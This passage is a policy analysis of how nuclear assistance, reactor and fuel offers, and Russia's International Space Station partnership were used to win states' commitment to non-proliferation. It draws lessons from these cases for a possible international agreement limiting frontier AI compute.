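The programme may also have made proliferation easier. The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of steps that turns uranium ore into reactor fuel and handles it after use. Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can also produce material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few per cent for most power reactors and around 90% for weapons, and the same machines can do both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel.

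*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) used four statistical models to test whether the agency's help was linked to weapons programmes. It found that states receiving fuel-cycle projects were more likely to have a weapons programme. It counted projects in two of the agency's own categories, the fuel cycle (excluding waste management) and nuclear engineering and technology. These categories are so broad that a course on running a power reactor can count alongside work closer to producing bomb material, so the link does not mean that the agency was teaching anyone to make a weapon.

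Getmansky's later data support part of this finding. Between 2004 and 2012, states with weapons programmes were more likely to receive technical cooperation of some kind, after she controlled for wealth and population. Their link with fuel-cycle projects was weak, and reached only the 10% significance level in one of her models. Her list of weapons programmes consists mainly of countries that already had the bomb. These include India, Pakistan and Israel, which built weapons decades before 2004, so the agency's later help cannot explain why they did so.

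The direction of cause is also uncertain in Brown and Kaplow's result. Training might enable a country's scientists to start a weapons programme and lead its leaders to think one is feasible. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to apply for fuel-cycle projects, which provide relevant skills and a respectable explanation for acquiring them. Other factors could also explain the result. A country with a large nuclear industry and a hostile neighbour would be more likely than most to seek reactor training and to consider a weapon. A statistical model can control for the industry and the neighbour, but not for what a government secretly intended when it applied.

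The second explanation is almost as troubling for a programme's designers as the first. If governments with weapons ambitions apply for the most sensitive courses, the agency has a screening problem even if its courses never changed anyone's mind, because it would be training the people it most needed to worry about. Stricter inspection offers some protection, and Getmansky is somewhat reassured by her finding that states far from the United States get more aid when they have accepted the protocol. The protocol lets inspectors visit more of the places where those states might misuse the aid.

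Brown and Kaplow studied what recipients of assistance did with their nuclear programmes, not whether the promise of assistance brought states into the treaty. Their findings are compatible with the promise having attracted many signatories or none. Suppose the promise persuaded twenty governments to renounce weapons they might otherwise have built, and the assistance helped one other government towards a bomb. Fuel-cycle aid could still be associated with weapons programmes, although the treaty would have done much more good than harm. To find out whether the promise persuaded states to join, a researcher would need to know which governments were undecided, what each was offered and when it signed. Getmansky's study does not answer this question either, because it begins in 2004, when almost every state had already joined.

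### Training in the skills that limits restrict

A state can leave the treaty with three months' notice and keep its trained engineers. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency's accounts still list a debt of $39,712 from North Korea for assessed programme costs, an old charge on countries that received technical cooperation. The debt shows that the agency could not collect a bill from a recipient that had left. It is not evidence that the agency's projects contributed to the weapon, and North Korea had other sources of expertise.

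As a precaution, the agency can teach subjects remote from weapons, such as how to date groundwater, and most of its spending already goes to such subjects. But the countries that want this training tend not to be the ones whose restraint matters, because governments with advanced industries want more advanced help. In Getmansky's data, poorer countries are more likely to receive projects in agriculture and health, while there is some evidence that fuel-cycle projects go more often to members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that export nuclear technology.

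An AI institution would have more trouble than the IAEA separating harmless training from training that helps states build frontier systems. A course on buying software for a tax office would reveal nothing about building them. But a course on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities would teach some of the skills developers use, because a good tester has to know how to draw those abilities out, often by training the model further. Graduates would be useful to both regulators and developers, and developers would probably pay them more.

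The risk might still be acceptable if the limits applied to something that a course cannot supply. A nuclear engineer cannot make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and an AI engineer cannot train a frontier model without a very large number of chips. As long as inspectors can account for the chips, a few hundred more skilled people may not matter much. But a cap on compute does not stop progress in algorithms, which takes the skills an advanced course would teach. The agreement would need to restrict some of the institution's most attractive courses, or accept that its graduates will make the cap less effective over time.

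## Reactors and fuel in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Individual governments could offer hesitant states permission to buy reactors and fuel, which was far more valuable than the IAEA's courses, but for several years they hardly used this offer to get states to join the treaty. In 1969 President Nixon told his advisers that there was to be "no arm twisting" of countries that had not joined. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, having earlier received nuclear technology from Canada and the United States. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) finds that Washington ordered a review of its policy within five days of the test. Canada tightened its export rules in December and began to refuse nuclear deals with any country that had not ratified the treaty.

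Most major suppliers did the same, according to the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons. In *Supply to Deny* (2019), she argues that nuclear technology then became an effective way to persuade states to join, and that Japan, Indonesia and Egypt joined partly to get it from Western suppliers. Her book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) places these cases in a wider theory of American leadership, in which the United States could use ordinary diplomacy, personal appeals from its leaders, rewards such as nuclear assistance, or coercion. Gibbons expects a request to be enough for countries closely tied to the American-led order, while less closely tied ones need a personal appeal or a reward, and adversaries face threats.

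The new condition had exceptions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, listed five countries outside the treaty that still had nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States in 1980: Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa and Spain. According to GAO's *Evaluation Of U.S. Efforts To Promote Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), American law by then required customers to accept inspection of all their civilian nuclear material, but did not require them to join the treaty. Officials told applicants that joining would help get an agreement through Congress.

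### Japan and Italy

Japan and Italy had both signed the treaty without ratifying it, and both relied on foreign suppliers for nuclear fuel. President Nixon had privately encouraged Japan's delay. In January 1972 he told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", meaning China. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, confirmed to Sato a year later that this was still American policy.

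Japanese opponents of the treaty gained a second argument after India's test, when the United States announced plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel. Neither country had ratified, so opponents could argue that Japan didn't need to ratify to keep its fuel. That argument weakened when Congress attacked the sales and the administration demanded inspection of every nuclear facility in both countries. Kissinger, now secretary of state, also reversed his advice. In February 1975 his deputy formally told the Japanese ambassador that Japan should ratify as soon as possible, and in September Kissinger added that ratification would simplify American exports. Japanese industry took notice when the main exporting countries met in London that November to coordinate their rules. O'Mahoney reports that a government representative told a parliamentary committee that staying out would damage Japan's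 nuclear power industry. Japan ratified in June 1976.

Italy faced blunter pressure to ratify the treaty. The oil embargo of 1973 had made nuclear power urgent, and the state electricity company wanted American credit for a programme that included four new plants. In January 1975 Fred Iklé, who ran the American arms control agency, warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might obstruct both credit and nuclear cooperation if Italy did not ratify. When the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome in March, the Italians asked for a uranium supply agreement. The Canadians promised only to consider it seriously once Italy had ratified.

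The Italian government tried to keep its fuel supply without joining the treaty. It asked for a waiver so that a European inspection agreement could cover Italy as a non-member, which would have satisfied its suppliers' inspection rules. Its partners refused, and Italy ratified in May 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told one of his ambassadors that the suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification". The senior diplomats who opposed the treaty never changed their minds. According to the American ambassador, the pressure worked by alerting their political superiors to the harm further delay would do.

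### South Korea

South Korea wanted to buy a power reactor and a research reactor from Canada. On 6 January 1975 the Canadian foreign minister wrote to his Korean counterpart that Canada would export the power reactor only if South Korea ratified the treaty. Korean ministers met on 23 January and agreed to recommend ratification to get the reactors. By 26 February the Canadian embassy had learned, in confidence, that President Park Chung Hee had decided to go ahead with ratification.

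Several scholars had credited the United States instead, because a senator introduced a resolution on 7 March to hold up a loan for another Korean reactor, and South Korea ratified the treaty on 23 April. O'Mahoney shows that Park made his decision before the resolution. Governments rarely announce when they decided, so it is easy to credit an inducement that came after the decision.

Park was pursuing nuclear weapons at the time, under a plan from late 1973 that would have cost $2 billion. Canada secured ratification, which brought an obligation to accept inspectors, but Park did not stop the programme until December 1976, when it had made little technical progress and the United States was threatening him. A government that intends to break a promise gives up little by making it, so it may accept a fairly modest offer. The states that sign an AI agreement most readily could therefore include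 some that do not intend to keep it.

### Indonesia and Egypt

Indonesia had no power reactors for a supplier to cut off. In January 1977 the American ambassador urged a senior defence official to support ratification. The State Department's *Indonesia and NPT* (1977) reports that the official seemed to expect Indonesia to follow its South-East Asian neighbours into the treaty, although the embassy had heard otherwise. Indonesia joined in July 1979. The State Department told GAO that the decision followed years of quiet diplomacy and a personal appeal by Vice President Walter Mondale. A year later President Carter asked Congress to approve a new nuclear cooperation agreement and welcomed Indonesia's membership (Carter, *United States-Indonesia Agreement on Nuclear Energy*, 1980).

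This is consistent with Gibbons's claim that technology was part of the reason Indonesia joined. But the new agreement updated an existing framework, so Indonesia had already been eligible for American cooperation before it joined. The stricter 1978 law may have made membership more useful, since members had to accept the inspections that the law required. It is hard to say how much this mattered compared with Mondale's appeal or the neighbours' example.

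Egypt is a better example of a state joining for a benefit it did not yet have. It signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it at the time. Multinational Monitor's *Egypt Moves into Nuclear Arena* (1981) reported that the government wanted eight nuclear plants to supply 40% of the country's electricity by 2000, but that its talks with the American company Westinghouse about the first two had stopped in 1979 in a dispute over American terms. Egypt's parliament then recommended signing whatever agreements would give the country access to the technology. Egypt ratified the treaty in February 1981, and in June it signed an agreement with the United States that allowed for about 2,000 megawatts of generating capacity and the fuel to run it.

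According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Egypt's only goal in ratifying the treaty was a nuclear power programme. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat quoted in *Egypt's Nuclear Program* (Gregory, 1995), gave a second reason. In 1980 the UN General Assembly had for the first time adopted by consensus a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and Israel had taken part. Egypt also had little to give up. It had reportedly asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and both had refused. In 1981 its only reactor was a two-megawatt research model.

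Egypt never received the American power reactors. Gregory attributes the country's slow progress mainly to a lack of money, weak political support and environmental concerns, and gives export controls at most a limited role. Egypt stayed in the treaty but complained that suppliers had broken their promises. An AI institution could not rely on a country to stay after a similar disappointment if that country could build a frontier system within a year or two of leaving.

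### Offers and threats

Suppliers gained leverage in all five cases by controlling something that the other government wanted. Only some of those governments already depended on it.

| State | Joined | What suppliers could grant or refuse | Already dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | April 1975 | Two Canadian reactors | No, a new purchase |
| Italy | May 1975 | Canadian uranium, American fuel and credit | Yes, for fuel |
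| Japan | June 1976 | Fuel and sensitive equipment | Yes |
| Indonesia | July 1979 | An updated American agreement | Only slightly |
| Egypt | February 1981 | American power reactors and fuel | No |

In the calculation for the invented states, an offer of new fuel and a threat to cut off existing fuel both add to E, the value that a state gets only by joining. The threat usually adds more, because a country that has built reactors and an electricity system around them loses the use of that investment if the fuel stops, while a country without reactors loses only its plans to build them.

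A supplier also has to deliver what it promised when an offer succeeds, whereas a threat burdens the supplier only when it fails and has to be carried out. Canada risked losing a reactor sale, while the United States risked quarrels with allies over many other issues. O'Mahoney thinks this may explain why American officials mostly hinted while Canadian officials made demands.

Successful threats to cut off supply are also hard to detect in statistics. Matthew Fuhrmann found that treaty members were no more likely than other states, on average, to receive civilian nuclear technology. O'Mahoney suggests that the states most afraid of losing their supply may have joined before anyone cut it off. No supplier had to carry out its threat in any of his three cases.

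A new AI institution would start without this kind of leverage because nobody would yet depend on it, so it could only offer benefits. It might be able to threaten to withdraw them later, once universities and ministries had built their work around its machines, but that would help it keep members rather than recruit them.

The United States offered technical assistance as a reward for joining. From 1975 it gave treaty members preference when it donated equipment and experts through the IAEA, and demand was so high that members received all of it. The budget rose from $300,000 to about $1 million a year. In 1978 the government announced a second programme of up to $1 million a year without finding out whether the first had persuaded anyone to join. The American arms control agency told GAO that some countries had joined with the promise of more assistance in mind, but that nobody could measure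 the connection. Members were also meant to have preference for American-funded fellowships, worth about $1.5 million in 1979, but non-members received them too. In O'Mahoney's account of Italy, Japan and South Korea, the governments argued about fuel, reactors and credit, with no mention of training.

### Other reasons for joining

Gibbons concludes that American influence explains her cases better than four alternatives do. A government might renounce nuclear weapons because an ally protects it, because it wants its neighbours bound by the same promise, or because its leaders rely on trade and foreign investment that a weapons programme would endanger. States might also join the treaty because they think its rules are fair.

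Her reviewers mostly accept that the United States mattered, but disagree about how. In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), Nicholas Miller objects to her claim that coercion was rare. He points out that the United States and Canada implied that Japan could lose its nuclear supplies, and he also sees pressure on Indonesia and threats against Egypt. Gibbons largely concedes the point and says she might now distinguish public coercion, which Washington reserved for adversaries and states with weak ties to it, from the private coercion it used on closer partners. This makes her cases weaker evidence for inducements, because a reward that came with a private threat would look more persuasive than it was.

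Another reviewer in the same discussion, Michal Onderco, notes that Gibbons worked mainly from American archives and that allies' role is somewhat hidden. Canada's role in South Korea suggests this is a serious problem. Tom Sauer counts three failures among her eleven cases: Indonesia and Egypt during the 1995 negotiations to make the treaty permanent, and Egypt again over the Additional Protocol. He also disputes her claim that Cuba joined in 2002 because it feared an American attack, pointing out that Cuba was short of energy and had decided to explore nuclear power.

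South Korea is the best case for the view that alliance pressure led states to join the treaty. Sukin (2023), reviewing *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, writes that threats to withdraw American military support were probably instrumental in South Korea's decision to join. O'Mahoney's dates count against this, since an American official said in late January 1975 that Washington had not made ratification a condition of any of its dealings with Seoul. American threats explain the end of South Korea's weapons programme in 1976 better than they explain the ratification. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, criticises Gibbons for not separating these two kinds of decision clearly enough. Some of the theories Gibbons rejects are about why states forgo weapons, whereas her own is about why they sign agreements.

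Some industrial countries also cared about equal treatment. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would expose their companies' secrets or raise their costs, while American and British competitors went uninspected. The United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian facilities to inspectors. This offer transferred no technology, but GAO says it contributed to the German and Japanese decisions to join. Leading AI states could similarly let inspectors into their own data centres first.

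### Buying out a programme early

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, asks how the United States could persuade friendly countries to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, which the treaty allows under inspection. He recommends large packages of political, economic and military assistance, but thinks they are likely to work only when a country is at the earliest stage of developing the technology. Once it has working facilities, persuading it to give them up is difficult or expensive. Volpe therefore sees some promise in offers to Saudi Arabia and Jordan, but little in offers to Japan or South Korea, whose nuclear industries are mature.

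The record available to Volpe was mixed. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan had agreed to forgo both technologies in their nuclear agreements with the United States, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia had resisted. Two of those four were among the newcomers that Volpe considers most open to persuasion. He can reply that Washington had not yet offered them enough, but he acknowledges that a larger package would give governments more reason to bluff.

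If the same argument applies to AI, it is better to approach potential hosts before they have built a frontier data centre or a company that depends on one. There may be little time to do so, because such a centre can be finished in months, whereas an enrichment programme usually takes years. The United States and China are far past the stage at which Volpe would expect a buy-out to work.

### Suppliers that asked for less

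A condition on nuclear sales works only if the customer cannot buy elsewhere. In 1975, while Canada and the United States were pressing Italy, West Germany agreed to supply a complete nuclear fuel cycle to Brazil, a strong opponent of the treaty. GAO cites this deal as the most notable sign that the United States had lost its monopoly on nuclear technology.

Egypt later benefited from the same competition. Western suppliers increasingly expected customers to accept the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. Foreign Minister Ahmed Aboul Gheit refused, and Reuters quoted him as opposing any link between nuclear supply and obligations beyond existing treaties. In 2015 Egypt signed an agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, for a power plant at Al Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast (Taha 2021, *Egypt's Quest for a Nuclear Future*). Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for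 the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, writes that Egypt also arranged Chinese assistance for the project, and finds little evidence that Russia or China presses its customers to accept the protocol.

Egypt remained a member of the treaty and subject to its ordinary inspections, so competition between suppliers did not undo the original bargain, but it did prevent the West from adding terms to it. An AI agreement would probably need new terms often, as its members lowered the cap on compute, and a rival supplier could make it harder to persuade states to accept each one.

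### From uranium to chips

Advanced AI chips resemble nuclear fuel in that many governments want them and few countries can supply them. A supplier can also offer permission to buy rather than a gift, as Canada did with South Korea, so the inducement costs it little. Suppliers would have to apply the condition consistently. Japan's doubts about the treaty grew when Washington offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, and potential hosts would likewise doubt an AI agreement if a favoured country received chips without accepting limits.

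Selling chips gives a supplier less lasting leverage than selling reactor fuel. A reactor needs regular refuelling, but a chip keeps working for years after its supplier stops selling. Rented computing time is more like fuel, because the data centre's owner can cut it off at once.

A more serious difference is that chips can be used as delivered to develop AI beyond the limits, while the fuel for most power reactors needs further enrichment or reprocessing before it can be used in a bomb. A large reward in chips would therefore itself bring the recipient closer to breaking the limits.

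The main suppliers would also have to accept limits themselves, because an agreement to limit frontier AI would be of little use if it exempted the United States and China. The United States asked Italy and Japan to give up weapons that it kept. It also has less leverage over China than it had over Japan in 1975. Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so it can offer to resume sales but has no comparable supply to cut off. If Chinese companies begin to export competitive chips, a potential host that refuses American conditions could turn to Beijing, much as Egypt turned to Moscow, unless both governments impose the same conditions.

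## Russia's place in the International Space Station

In 1993 the United States offered Russia a full partnership in the International Space Station, which is closer to membership of a shared AI institution than reactors or fuel are. In return, Russia had to restrict its exports of missile technology, starting with a sale to India. Russia accepted, but it also received hundreds of millions of dollars and avoided new American sanctions, so its decision cannot be attributed to the station alone.

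### The sale to India

By 1992 Glavkosmos, the trading arm of the Russian space industry, had agreed to supply India's space agency, ISRO, with rocket engines and the technology and training to build more. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) put the contract at about $350 million. The engines were cryogenic, meaning they burn extremely cold liquefied gases, in this case hydrogen and oxygen. India wanted them to launch weather and communications satellites.

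The United States objected on the basis of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a pact in which 18 Western countries had by then agreed not to export technology for missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Space rockets raise the same concern because much of their technology also works in ballistic missiles (Zaborsky, *Economics vs. Nonproliferation*, 2000). Russia had not joined the pact, but Washington believed it had promised to respect the rules. In May 1992 the United States barred Glavkosmos and ISRO from receiving American equipment or selling anything in America.

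The military case against these engines was weak. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reports that 60 scientists, many of them American, dismissed it because nobody can store a rocket loaded with liquid hydrogen, and fuelling one could take up to three months. No country had used such an engine in a ballistic missile. American officials still distrusted India, which had nuclear weapons and a dangerous dispute with Pakistan. Whoever was right, Russia would lose income and some of its reputation as a supplier if it cancelled the sale, but its own military would be no weaker.

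*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) includes a history of the negotiations. At a meeting with President Clinton in Vancouver in April 1993, President Yeltsin reportedly suggested that Russia might cancel the contract if the United States made up the lost revenue. The Americans reportedly replied that a role in the space station and access to the commercial satellite launch market were incentive enough. The United States could close that market to Russia because most communications satellites contained American technology and needed an American export licence to reach a Russian launch site. In June it threatened to do so by extending the sanctions to more Russian organisations.

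Russia gave way on 15 July, agreeing to follow the pact's rules and to withhold the engine-building technology from India, although it could still deliver finished engines. The next day NASA, the American space agency, signed an agreement with its Russian counterpart to study a larger Russian role in the station. On 2 September the two governments signed a memorandum on missile exports, along with agreements on commercial launches and human spaceflight. The existing station partners (the United States, Japan, Canada and nine European countries) formally invited Russia on 6 December, and it accepted ten days later. Russia became a member of the missile pact in August 1995.

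The first round of sanctions had not stopped the sale after 14 months. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that the Russian government resisted until Washington tied compliance to the launch market and the station. This is fairly good evidence that the offer mattered. But the threat of wider sanctions came in the same few weeks, so nobody can say whether Russia would have accepted the offer without that threat.

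### Separating the station from the money

Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, who had led the Russian team in the final talks in Washington, told a parliamentary hearing that staying on good terms with the United States would bring in about $600 million, while the Indian contract was worth only $350 million. He added that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor from the launch market. By this account, Russia gained $250 million, not counting any value in being a partner. Koptev had a reason to make the American figure look large because he was defending an unpopular deal, but he did choose to defend it on financial grounds.

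Russia may also have given up less than the full value of the contract. Glavkosmos claimed that it had already transferred about 80% of the technology, but the chief American negotiator denied that Russia had transferred any significant missile technology.

The United States declined in April to compensate Russia for its losses, but in September it agreed to pay Russia $400 million for services during the first phases of cooperation, including American stays on Russia's existing space station, Mir. The payments soon grew. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put NASA's purchases from Russia at nearly $650 million for the fiscal years 1994 to 1997 and called them by far the largest transfer of American public funds to the Russian government and Russian organisations. The purchases were partly meant to keep engineers from selling their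 skills abroad, as were the grants that Western governments gave to former weapons scientists.

NASA received real goods and services for this money, so it was not a bribe. But it was worth more to Russia than ordinary trade would have been, because the Russian government had sharply cut its own orders from the space industry.

Commercial launches provided further income. The 1993 agreement let Russia launch nine satellites into geostationary orbit by the end of 2000, at prices within 7.5% of what Western companies charged. Zaborsky cites testimony from the American company Lockheed Martin that it had transferred about $1.5 billion to Russia through its joint projects by 1999. One expert whom Logsdon and Millar consulted thought the station gave Russia visibility and limited financial support, while commercial contracts brought in most of the hard currency.

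Without NASA's money, a place on the station would have been a much weaker offer. Russia had to build and launch its own share of the hardware, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected NASA's purchases to improve Russia's chances of doing so. A middle power invited into a joint AI laboratory might also need help paying its share. In that case, the institution and the money would work together, and it would be unclear which had persuaded the government to accept limits.

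The United States also had its own reasons to want Russia in the station project. In March 1993, Koptev and the head of Energia, Russia's main human-spaceflight company, had written to NASA that merging the two countries' station programmes could save billions of dollars. In June the House of Representatives approved the station's funding by a single vote, 216 to 215. A year later, with Russia included, the margin was more than a hundred votes. These interests made the American promise easier to believe, because breaking it would have endangered the station as well as the missile agreement.

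### Partnership as an emblem of great-power status

Only the Soviet Union and the United States had ever launched people into space, and Russia could no longer easily afford to continue. In 1993, Roald Sagdeev, a former director of Soviet space science who had moved to Maryland, and his colleague Michael Nacht argued for a partnership. They said that Russian hardliners were exploiting people's fear of diminished international standing, and that staying in space would let Russia keep its technological prestige while it reduced its nuclear arsenal. Leon Fuerth, one of the main architects of the arrangement, called it a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". Logsdon and Millar list five main American reasons for inviting Russia that went beyond the space programme, including preserving human spaceflight as a symbol of Russia's great-power status.

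Many politicians and journalists in Moscow thought the deal was humiliating. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the chairman of parliament and a rival of Yeltsin, said that scrapping the Indian contract would be "a national disgrace". Civic Union, a bloc of opposition parties, accused the government of trading the country's interests for American political support. The newspaper Pravda asked who would ever deal with Russia again if it depended so heavily on "Uncle Sam". Glavkosmos argued that Koptev had no authority to make the agreement, and parliament claimed the right to ratify it.

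Russia therefore lost prestige by making the concession before it gained any from the partnership, since the station's first modules did not reach orbit until 1998. In the calculation for the invented states, the prestige of membership was a small positive number, but it can be negative if the public sees membership as a reward for obeying a foreign power. Washington made that view more likely by threatening new sanctions and setting a deadline. An AI agreement that offered every state the same published terms would probably cause less offence than a demand addressed to one government.

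The experts whom Logsdon and Millar consulted in 2000 disagreed about whether the United States should have tried to flatter Russia. One thought that equal status on the station had become an asset for President Putin and gave Washington some influence over him. Another approved of the station as a "psychological fig leaf" for a country that knew how far it had fallen behind. A third objected that the United States had spent the 1990s calling Russia a great power while acting in ways that showed its weakness, which humiliated it further. Some critics in Russia believed that the Americans wanted to learn from the country's long experience of orbital flight and would then push it aside.

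Some engineers gained prestige from the partners they worked with. One of the experts argued that working with leading Western firms showed Russians that they could compete at the highest level, which sales to poorer countries could not do. A joint AI laboratory might appeal to researchers in a similar way if it did work they respected.

The Russian case is a favourable one for prestige as an inducement, because Russia brought something the other partners could not supply and the plans put its modules at the core of the station. The United States worked out the new design with Russia and only then asked Japan, Canada and the Europeans, its partners since 1988, to approve it. A middle power with no frontier laboratory could not expect treatment like Russia's in a joint AI project.

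Russia also gave up an export contract but kept launching cosmonauts, the activity it was proud of. Limits on frontier AI, by contrast, would restrict the work that gives a leading developer its prestige. A closer parallel would be offering a state a partnership in a joint laboratory in return for a promise not to export advanced chips or the weights of powerful models. The space station suggests that such an offer could succeed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a government could be persuaded to stop its own training runs.

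### Whether the partners complied

NASA paid for the main study of what the bargain achieved, by Logsdon and Millar. The two editors had full independence, although NASA reviewed a draft. They asked ten specialists in Russian affairs and security policy to write short papers, and nine of them met for a day in December 2000. The editors then selected quotations without naming the speakers. Fuerth addressed the meeting, and one of the specialists, Rose Gottemoeller, had helped to develop the 1993 initiatives at the White House. The study collected informed opinion, some of it from people assessing their own policy, and did not try to measure results directly.

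Most of the group thought that space cooperation had improved Russian behaviour on missile exports. Hardly any of the main Russian station contractors had been publicly implicated in serious export violations, and the United States had punished few if any of them. Firms without American business had more often sought riskier customers. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export control department and a commission to review sales, which had recently rejected a proposed contract with Taiwan. Most of the exporters among its 104 facilities had staff responsible for export decisions.

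This comparison cannot show that the station caused the difference. NASA and American companies chose the strongest Russian firms, which had the most to sell in the West and the least need of customers like Iran. The same firms also received most of the commercial contracts, so here too the effect of a place on the station cannot be separated from the effect of the money. Some firms may also have broken the rules without being caught. One participant described China's Shenzhou spacecraft as an obvious upgrade of the Russian Soyuz, and took it as a sign of how much technology could leave Russia without the United States noticing.

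One dissenter called the effect on proliferation "hardly significant", because the station involved only a small part of the Russian rocket community and the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and widely available. Another thought that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger of scientists going abroad because they wanted to attract Western money. Some also worried that American payments were propping up an industry that still served the Russian military.

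The group expected little effect on the Russian government's wider policy. One participant warned that the space programme would not make Moscow end its relationship with Iran, because it was too lucrative. Logsdon and Millar conclude that cooperation had significant influence within the space sector, but less the further a policy area was from it. A shared AI laboratory might similarly win over the scientists who worked there without changing what the defence ministry did.

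### Iran and the ban on payments

Congress had lost patience by the time of the assessment. *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005) describes reports that emerged in 1996 that Russian organisations were helping Iran with missile engines, guidance and training. The United States imposed sanctions on seven Russian organisations in 1998 and on three more in January 1999. Later that year, the chairman of the House Science Committee said published reports had linked parts of the Russian Space Agency to violations of the missile rules. If those reports were accurate, the agency's new export controls had not reached everyone it supervised.

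NASA paid Russia about $800 million between 1994 and 1998. The Iran Nonproliferation Act, which became law in March 2000, barred most American payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia opposed the spread of weapons of mass destruction to Iran, that it was making a sustained effort to prevent it, and that no part of its space agency had made a forbidden transfer for at least a year. Neither President Clinton nor President George W. Bush ever made the certification.

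Supporters of the ban argued that it gave the Russian space agency a strong financial reason to press for compliance at home. Critics replied that Russia's defence and atomic energy ministries were also responsible for transfers to Iran and lost nothing under the law. In 2003 the CIA still reported that Russian organisations supplied missile technology to Iran, India and China. Iran's medium-range missile progressed more slowly than analysts had predicted in 1998, though Squassoni and Smith do not credit the law with this.

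The United States had more success with smaller rewards that it could repeat. Russia's quota of satellite launches had reached 16 by December 1998, and Russia demanded 25. The United States refused to raise it unless Russia did more to stop missile exports. In July 1999 the Russian parliament passed a law that provided a legal basis for stopping missile transfers and punishing violators, and President Clinton then allowed four more launches. But Zaborsky thinks such quotas work best early in a negotiation and cannot stay effective for decades. By 2000 American satellite companies were demanding an end to the quotas because they needed Russian rockets.

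A compute quota could work similarly, with extra compute each year for a state that tightened its controls. But the owners of the compute might also come to depend on customers they were meant to be able to refuse.

### Who depended on whom

The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that the partners could not complete the station if Russia failed to deliver its parts. After construction began, NASA came to depend on Russia for transport as well. Under a 1996 agreement, Russia had to provide 11 Soyuz spacecraft, which carried crews and served as lifeboats. The last was due to return in April 2006, and Russia would not continue the service for free. The United States had cancelled its own lifeboat, and after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 it planned to retire the remaining shuttles in 2010.

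Congress could not easily enforce its ban and also keep American astronauts on the station for long stays. In November 2005 it exempted station purchases from the ban until 2012. It relaxed this penalty even though the findings at the start of U.S. Congress' *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* (2005) quote the CIA's judgement that Russian organisations had continued to supply missile technology.

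In September 2008, weeks after Russian forces fought in Georgia, Congress extended NASA's exemption to 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA’s Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008) explains that a Soyuz took three years to build, so NASA had to order at once to have seats in 2012. Congress granted further extensions in 2013 and 2019, according to *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing*.

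When the last shuttle retired in 2011, the Soyuz became the only way to reach the station. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) reports that NASA bought 70 Soyuz seats for flights between 2006 and 2020, for about $3.9 billion in total. The price of a round trip rose from about $21 million to $86 million. The United States had first paid Russia $400 million as part of a bargain for restraint, but later paid almost ten times as much for seats because it had no other transport.

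American dependence on Russia eased in 2020, when SpaceX began to carry crews, but neither country can yet run the station alone. At least one American and one Russian must be aboard to operate the two connected segments. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought heavy Western sanctions, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Russia's space agency, said that the partners "cannot manage without Russia". Russian cargo craft deliver fuel and correct the station's orbit (Cheddar's *Russian space chief sanctions could imperil space station*). That year the two sides agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Russia agreed to continue these exchanges and to support the station until 2030.

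Mutual dependence kept the partnership going through two wars, but it also made exclusion almost useless as a punishment. In the economic model of the Kyoto Protocol, the other countries would not exclude the United States because they needed its research. NASA similarly needed Russian spacecraft. A joint AI laboratory would face the same problem if one member supplied all its chips or ran its only large data centre. Its founders could avoid this by arranging a second supplier for every essential part. The laboratory could then suspend a member and keep working, although each government would also have less power to stop the others from sidelining it.

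### What India lost and built

India was not a party to the bargain and received nothing for the technology it lost. Its original contract was for two engines and the means to build more. FlightGlobal reported that the new contract gave India seven finished engines, and that the country was spending almost half of its $330 million space budget for 1995–96 on developing the rocket that would use them.

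India began its own cryogenic engine project in 1994. The engine first flew in 2010 and stopped after two seconds when a pump failed (Davis, 2014). A launch with a Russian engine eight months later also failed. The Indian engine succeeded on 5 January 2014, which made India the sixth country to master the technology, according to a government answer published by the Parliament of India (2014).

The cancelled transfer probably delayed India by years, but not by the full two decades, because mastering such an engine would have taken time even with Russian help. SpaceTech Asia notes that India based its first engine on a Russian design, while a larger engine that flew in June 2017 was entirely Indian. By then India had joined the missile pact that the United States had once invoked against it. Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal curbs hit cryogenic engine project* quotes the State Department's June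 2016 welcome, which praised India's "excellent non-proliferation and export control credentials".

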